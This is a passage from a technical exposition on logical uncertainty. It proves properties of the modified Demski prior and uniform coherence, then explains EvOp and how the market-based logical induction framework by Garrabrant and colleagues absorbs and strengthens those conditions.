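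Once $\phi_n$ and $\neg\phi_n$ have both come up, exactly one of them is on the list. They cannot both be there, because a short proof derives a contradiction from them. Suppose neither is there. Then $\mathrm{Con}_n$ rejected each of them when its turn came. Extra sentences never turn a rejection into an acceptance, so whichever came first would still be rejected if we added it to the longer list that existed when the second came up. $\mathrm{Con}_n$ would then reject that longer list with either sentence added, so by the second test it would reject the list itself, which it had already accepted. It follows that $M^*_n(\phi_n) + M^*_n(\neg\phi_n)$ tends to 1.

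Condition 1 now follows immediately. The negation of $\bot$ is a theorem, so its probability tends to 1 and the probability of $\bot$ tends to 0.

For condition 3, suppose $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ form a partition of truth for every $n$. The sentences "exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true" form a quickly computable sequence of theorems, so for large $n$ the nth of them is almost certainly on the list. The list also almost certainly contains each of $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ or its negation. If it contained more than one of the three, or none, a contradiction would have a short proof and $\mathrm{Con}_n$ would have rejected the list. The list therefore contains exactly one of the three with probability tending to 1, so their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit. The proof that exactly one is true can be arbitrarily long, because $M^*$ never has to find it.

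Condition 2 needs a different argument. If each $\phi_n$ implies the next, then in $T^*$ the sentences are either all false or false up to some point and true from there on. If $\phi_k$ is the first true one, the program that prints the negations of the sentences before $\phi_k$, followed by $\phi_k$, $\phi_{k+1}$ and so on, prints only sentences in $T^*$. The argument for theorems applies to this program too, so the chance that $\phi_n$ is on the stage-$n$ list tends to 1. If all the sentences are false in $T^*$, the chance tends to 0. $M^*_n(\phi_n)$ is the average of these chances over all the cases, weighted by the probability of each case. The weights do not depend on $n$, so the average converges, and its limit is the probability that at least one of the sentences is true in $T^*$.

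The same reasoning, applied to a sequence that repeats a single sentence $\phi$, shows that the stage-$n$ list and $T^*$ almost certainly agree about $\phi$ once $n$ is large. This proves the other half of Theorem 6, that $M^*_n(\phi)$ tends to $P^*(\phi)$.

### Cost and speed

Even at stage 5, $M^*$ uses 32 strings of 32 bits, or 1,024 bits, so $M^*_5(\phi)$ is an average over $2^{1024}$ (a 309-digit number) equally likely inputs. Sampling a few inputs at random would give an estimate of the average, but each run would still need $\mathrm{Con}_n$ to search all proofs of up to $2^n$ symbols. In the example with the 20-bit programs, copies become plentiful around stage 40. A single run at that stage uses about a trillion strings and runs $U$ for up to a trillion steps on each before checking consistency.

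The number of stages is a separate problem, and a faster computer would not reduce that number. We can calculate $N_0$, the stage by which $w$ has probably come up, from the length of $w$. But $N_1$ depends on how long $\mathrm{Con}_n$ takes to rule out the programs before $w$ whose output contradicts T. Until $\mathrm{Con}_n$ finds a proof of the contradiction, such a program can keep the sentences of $w$ off the list. No computable function of the program's length bounds the length of the shortest such proof.

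The missing bound cannot be computed, so no better proof could supply it. Suppose we could compute, from the length of any program that prints theorems, a stage after which $M^*$ always gives those theorems probabilities above 2/3. Then for any sentence $\phi$, we could take a program that prints $\phi$ forever and one that prints $\neg\phi$ forever, and compute the stage for each. We could then choose a stage $n$ later than both and large enough for $\mathrm{Con}_n$ to reflect the conflict between $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$, so that their probabilities cannot both be above 2/3. If $\phi$ is a theorem, $M^*_n(\phi)$ is above 2/3, and if T refutes $\phi$, $M^*_n(\neg\phi)$ is. Checking which probability is above 2/3 would therefore distinguish theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do reliably.

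*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies another source of delay in priors of this kind. A program may not print a sentence until after the chosen time limit, so no limit fixed in advance guarantees an estimate of a given accuracy. $M^*$ must therefore converge without any indication of how far its current estimates are from their limits.

### The consistency of Peano Arithmetic

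In the earlier example, T is PA and the nth claim, $\gamma_n$, is that no PA proof of length up to $n$ ends in a contradiction. The probability that $M^*$ gives $\gamma_n$ at stage $n$ tends to 1, as it does for any uniformly coherent scheme. This also holds if $\gamma_n$ covers proofs of length up to $2^{2^{2^n}}$, far more than $\mathrm{Con}_n$ could examine at stage $n$.

Now consider the general claim that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove it, so its negation, "PA has a proof of a contradiction", is consistent with PA. If $w$ is a program that prints only this negation, $P^*$ gives the negation a probability of at least $2^{-|w|}$. The probability of the general claim is therefore at most $1 - 2^{-|w|}$, however many of the $\gamma_n$ are on the list. If $w$ is 1,000 bits long, the guaranteed gap is only $2^{-1000}$, but it never closes. (The true gap may be larger, since other programs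 can also lead to the negation.)

When the first random string starts with $w$, the false claim that PA has a proof of a contradiction enters $T^*$ at the start. Algorithm 1 still accepts the program that prints $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3, \dots$ when it comes up later. $T^*$ then contains that false claim along with claims that rule out a proof of length 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. These claims are consistent, because deriving a contradiction from them would take infinitely many of the $\gamma_n$, and a proof can use only finitely many. Logicians interpret such theories using nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number but still obey the axioms of PA. In $T^*$, the supposed proof has a nonstandard length.

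Demski's 2012 prior behaves the same way. Demski acknowledged that the probability of a general claim need not approach 1 under it, no matter how many instances are confirmed. He thought this fitted the semantics of first-order logic but seemed undesirable in other cases.

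## What the definition leaves out, and how logical induction absorbed it

A person who cannot compute the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. The definition of uniform coherence doesn't require this, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge at the end of *Inductive Coherence*. The probabilities of the ten possible digits only have to add up to 1 in the limit, so assigning 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits is as acceptable as assigning 0.1 to each.

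The paper also states the missing requirement more precisely. Suppose a tenth of the computations in a series output 1 and the rest output 0, and no polynomial-time method predicts the outputs with a lower average squared error than always answering 1/10. A good scheme should answer about 1/10 until it has the resources to compute the output. The authors saw no reason to expect this of a uniformly coherent scheme.

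### Learning frequencies when the answers come late

Garrabrant had already worked on this problem with Demski and others in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016). Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections start with a 1. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. A program passes if the probability it assigns to the nth one starting with a 1 tends to $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$. The paper describes an algorithm that passes and also finds the right frequency for other simple sequences of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin.

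*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a more general version of the problem. A program is given the results of small computations and has to predict the results of larger ones. It makes many further predictions before it learns whether an earlier one was right, and these delays grow without limit. The correct probability for a fixed digit of π is hard to define, so the paper mostly considers random outcomes, which have true probabilities.

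A common way to choose among forecasters is to compare their total errors, but this fails when the delay before they learn the outcomes keeps growing. In the paper's example, forecasters predict the first of a series of fair coins once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they learn how each coin landed only after their last prediction about it. The best forecaster always answers 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who is always certain of heads has a squared error of either 0 or 1 per prediction.

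Suppose the fourth coin lands heads. Even if the gambler was wrong about the first three coins, its total error is only 111, while the best forecaster's is about 278 (a quarter of 1,111). If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler's total rises by 10,000 and the best forecaster's by only 2,500. The lead keeps changing this way forever, so the totals never show which forecaster is better.

Researchers usually ask for a forecaster whose average regret tends to zero, where regret is the amount by which its total error exceeds that of the best forecaster available. No forecaster can achieve this if there is also a gambler who is always certain of tails. It would have to lean the right way on every new coin, but it is bound to lean the wrong way infinitely often, and each time its total error ends up much larger than that of one of the gamblers. The paper puts the gap at 15% or more of the largest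 possible total error. This is right for a forecaster that always answers 0.5, but one that had been lucky with the earlier coins might trail by only 12.5%. Giving later predictions less weight would fix this example, but the problem returns if the number of predictions per coin grows faster.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse selection of their predictions. After including one prediction, it waits to learn the outcome before including another. In the coin example, at most one prediction per coin counts, so a gambler can no longer make up its losses with one lucky coin. EvOp scores each forecaster against every other forecaster and follows the one whose worst score is best.

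If some forecaster in the collection gives the true probabilities on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the same values. There is no such guarantee if the best forecaster is good but doesn't give the true probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues say that calling the bounds on convergence time "weak" is an understatement. The bounds are infinite if the outcomes come from running arbitrary programs, some of which never halt.

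The authors expected similar behaviour on fixed computations that look random to every forecaster, but they had no satisfactory definition of looking random to forecasters with limited time. They also had no reason to expect the probabilities EvOp gives a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Any uniformly coherent scheme must meet this condition in the limit, but uniform coherence does not provide the guarantees proved for EvOp.

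MIRI presented the two papers in April 2016 as solutions to separate subproblems of logical uncertainty. One paper combined logic with probability and the other came out of machine learning, and the methods used for one problem did not seem to help with the other. MIRI described the two solutions as "quite difficult to reconcile" and left open whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

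### Probabilities as prices

Five months later, *Logical Induction* answered that question. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as a price. A share in a sentence $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, and $P_n(\phi)$ is the price of a share on day $n$. If $P_n(\phi) = 0.75$, anyone can buy or sell shares in $\phi$ for 75 cents that day.

Meanwhile, a slow deductive process lists more and more theorems of T. By day $n$ it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is still possible on day $n$ if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true.

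A trader is a program that produces its buy and sell orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The orders can depend on prices through day $n$, but must vary continuously with them. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price.

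We value a trader's holdings on a given day by adding up its cash and shares in each world that is still possible. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all possible worlds, are bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor over T if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose T proves $\phi \lor \psi$ but proves neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$, and shares in $\phi$ cost 20 cents while shares in $\psi$ cost 30 cents. A trader buys ten of each for \$5. It could lose all \$5, because both sentences are false in some possible worlds. Once the deductive process lists $\phi \lor \psi$, at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least \$10 and the trader is at least \$5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same, it could keep buying without further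 risk, and its gains would have no limit. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore add up to at least \$1 in the limit.

### One criterion for both kinds of pattern

Now take a quickly computable sequence of theorems. A trader buys one share in $\phi_n$ on a day $n$ when it costs less than 90 cents, waits until the deductive process has confirmed $\phi_n$, and then looks for another such day. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains more than 10 cents each time. If the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ were below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any threshold below \$1, so $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1. The length of the proofs doesn't matter, because the trader can wait as long as it needs to. (In the full proof, the trader buys gradually around the threshold, to keep its orders continuous.)

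Traders can exploit wrong frequencies in a similar way. Suppose that on each day $n$, a share in the claim that the $n$th of a series of remote digits of π is a 7 costs 20 cents, although only one in ten of these claims is true. A trader that sells one share in each claim collects \$2 for every ten shares and pays out \$1 on average. It has to limit how many unsettled claims it has bet on at once, but it can still make unlimited gains over time.

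The general result (Theorem 4.4.2) applies to a quickly computable sequence of sentences that T can prove or refute. If a fraction $p$ of them is true, and no polynomial-time method can select a subsequence with a different fraction, even using the market's prices, then $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to $p$. For the digits of π, the limit is 10%, assuming no such method can predict them.

*Logical Induction* describes a counterpart to the problem with the repeated coins. Sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and a remote digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. The overall fraction of true sentences swings up and down forever, so Theorem 4.4.2 does not apply. A stronger version, Theorem 4.4.5, considers only selections that put a limited total weight on the sentences between any day and a certain later day, which gives time for earlier answers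 to arrive. This is much like EvOp's sparse comparison, and *Logical Induction* refers to the paper on unbounded delays for the reasons behind it. If the digits are hard to predict, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 50 cents.

The probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to the ten possible values of a remote digit therefore add up to 1 in the limit, and each tends to 1/10 if the digits are unpredictable.

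Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a program can compute such a market. Their algorithm goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, gives each one limited budgets, and combines them into a single large trader that includes more of them every day. Because the large trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which it would buy only shares already at the maximum price and sell only shares already at the minimum. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the large trader can gain only a tiny amount each day. Its total gains stay limited, and so do those of every trader it includes.

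### Every logical inductor is uniformly coherent

Let $P_n$ be the prices of a logical inductor over T, and let $P_\infty(\phi)$ be the limit of $P_n(\phi)$. These prices are computable rational numbers, so they form an approximation scheme. The "efficiently computable" sequences in the logical induction paper are the same as the quickly computable ones. The three conditions of uniform coherence then follow from that paper's theorems.

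Condition 1 requires the probability of a contradiction to tend to 0. This follows from Theorem 4.1.2, which shows that the limits $P_\infty$ form a coherent distribution.

Condition 3 concerns three quickly computable sequences that form a partition of truth for every $n$. Theorem 4.5.1 covers partitions of any fixed size. If the three sentences' prices add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share in each. Eventually exactly one of the shares is worth \$1 in every possible world, so the trader makes 10 cents. If the prices add up to \$1.10, the trader sells one share in each. The sum must therefore tend to \$1.

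For condition 2, suppose T proves $\phi_n \to \phi_{n+1}$ for every $n$. Since $P_\infty$ is coherent, the numbers $P_\infty(\phi_1), P_\infty(\phi_2), P_\infty(\phi_3), \dots$ never decrease. They cannot exceed 1, so they converge to some $p$. We still have to show that the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ converges to the same number. Applied to this sequence, Theorem 4.5.5 gives

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P_\infty(\phi_n) \le \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) \le \limsup_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) \le \limsup_{n\to\infty} P_\infty(\phi_n).$$

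The first and last of these are both $p$, so $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to $p$.

The intuition again comes from trading. Suppose $p = 0.6$ but $\phi_n$ costs only 50 cents on day $n$ for infinitely many $n$. For large $n$, the price will eventually rise to about 60 cents, so a trader can buy a share on day $n$, sell it later for a profit of about 10 cents, and repeat, even if T never proves or disproves $\phi_n$.

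In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues list the three conditions under the name "inductive coherence" and note that these theorems imply them. They call logical induction "a much stronger notion".

### Not every uniformly coherent scheme is a logical inductor

To see that the converse fails, let $I$ be the sentence "PA is inconsistent". PA cannot refute $I$, so PA + $I$ is consistent, even though $I$ is false. Let $Q$ be a logical inductor over PA + $I$. By the argument above, $Q$ is uniformly coherent with respect to PA + $I$.

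$Q$ is also uniformly coherent with respect to PA. Conditions 2 and 3 apply to sequences for which the theory proves certain implications or partitions. PA + $I$ proves everything that PA does, so $Q$ already meets these conditions for every sequence they apply to under PA.

But $I$ is a theorem of PA + $I$, so $Q_n(I)$ tends to 1. By Theorem 4.6.2, if PA cannot prove a sentence, a logical inductor over PA must give that sentence a limiting probability below 1. $Q$ is therefore not a logical inductor over PA.

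A trader can exploit $Q$ when the deductive process lists only theorems of PA. As the price of $I$ rises towards \$1, the price of $\neg I$ falls towards 0. The trader buys one share in $\neg I$ when it costs less than 50 cents, another when it costs less than 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than \$1 in total. PA never refutes $\neg I$, so there is always a possible world in which every share is worth \$1. In that world, the trader's holdings are worth at least \$99 after a hundred purchases, and their value grows without limit as it keeps buying.

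Uniform coherence thus allows a scheme's probability for a sentence to approach 1 even if T neither proves nor refutes the sentence, as long as this is consistent with everything T proves. $M^*$ does not do this, because $P^*$ gives positive probability to every sentence that T does not refute, but the three conditions do not require that of every scheme.

Several other results in *Logical Induction* follow from uniform coherence alone. For example, if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent and $f$ is a computable function, then a logical inductor over PA assigns a probability tending to 1 to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within $f(n)$ symbols. Like the earlier claims about PA's consistency, these claims form a quickly computable sequence of theorems of PA, so the result holds for any uniformly coherent scheme. The same reasoning applies to the result that,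 if a fast procedure lists only programs that halt, the probability that the $n$th program halts tends to 1.

Logical inductors also have accurate beliefs about their own probabilities, which the three conditions do not guarantee. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore converges to 80 cents, so closely that no polynomial-time trader can profit from predicting which side it will fall on.

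### What logical induction did not fix

Logical inductors are no more practical than $M^*$. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that has influenced practical methods. They suggest that a market with only linear-time traders would need less computation, but it would lack some of the guarantees. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, when someone needs an answer.

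The definition still allows any probabilities for a finite number of days. If we change all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor. No computable function gives, for each theorem $\phi$ and margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price of $\phi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$. The reason is much the same as for $M^*$, since a program could use such a function to decide which sentences T proves.

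General claims also remain a problem. As with $M^*$, the probability that PA is consistent stays below 1 in the limit. No computable scheme can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim whose instances are all true.

The modified Demski prior also influenced later attempts at a Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty, which start from a fixed prior and update it as proofs arrive. With this approach, someone who chooses which theorems to reveal, and in what order, may be able to push a reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence up and down forever. Sam Eisenstat devised a prior, also built from randomly drawn sentences, that prevents this. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extended Eisenstat's approach by randomly drawing programs that can print infinitely many sentences, as the modified Demski prior does.
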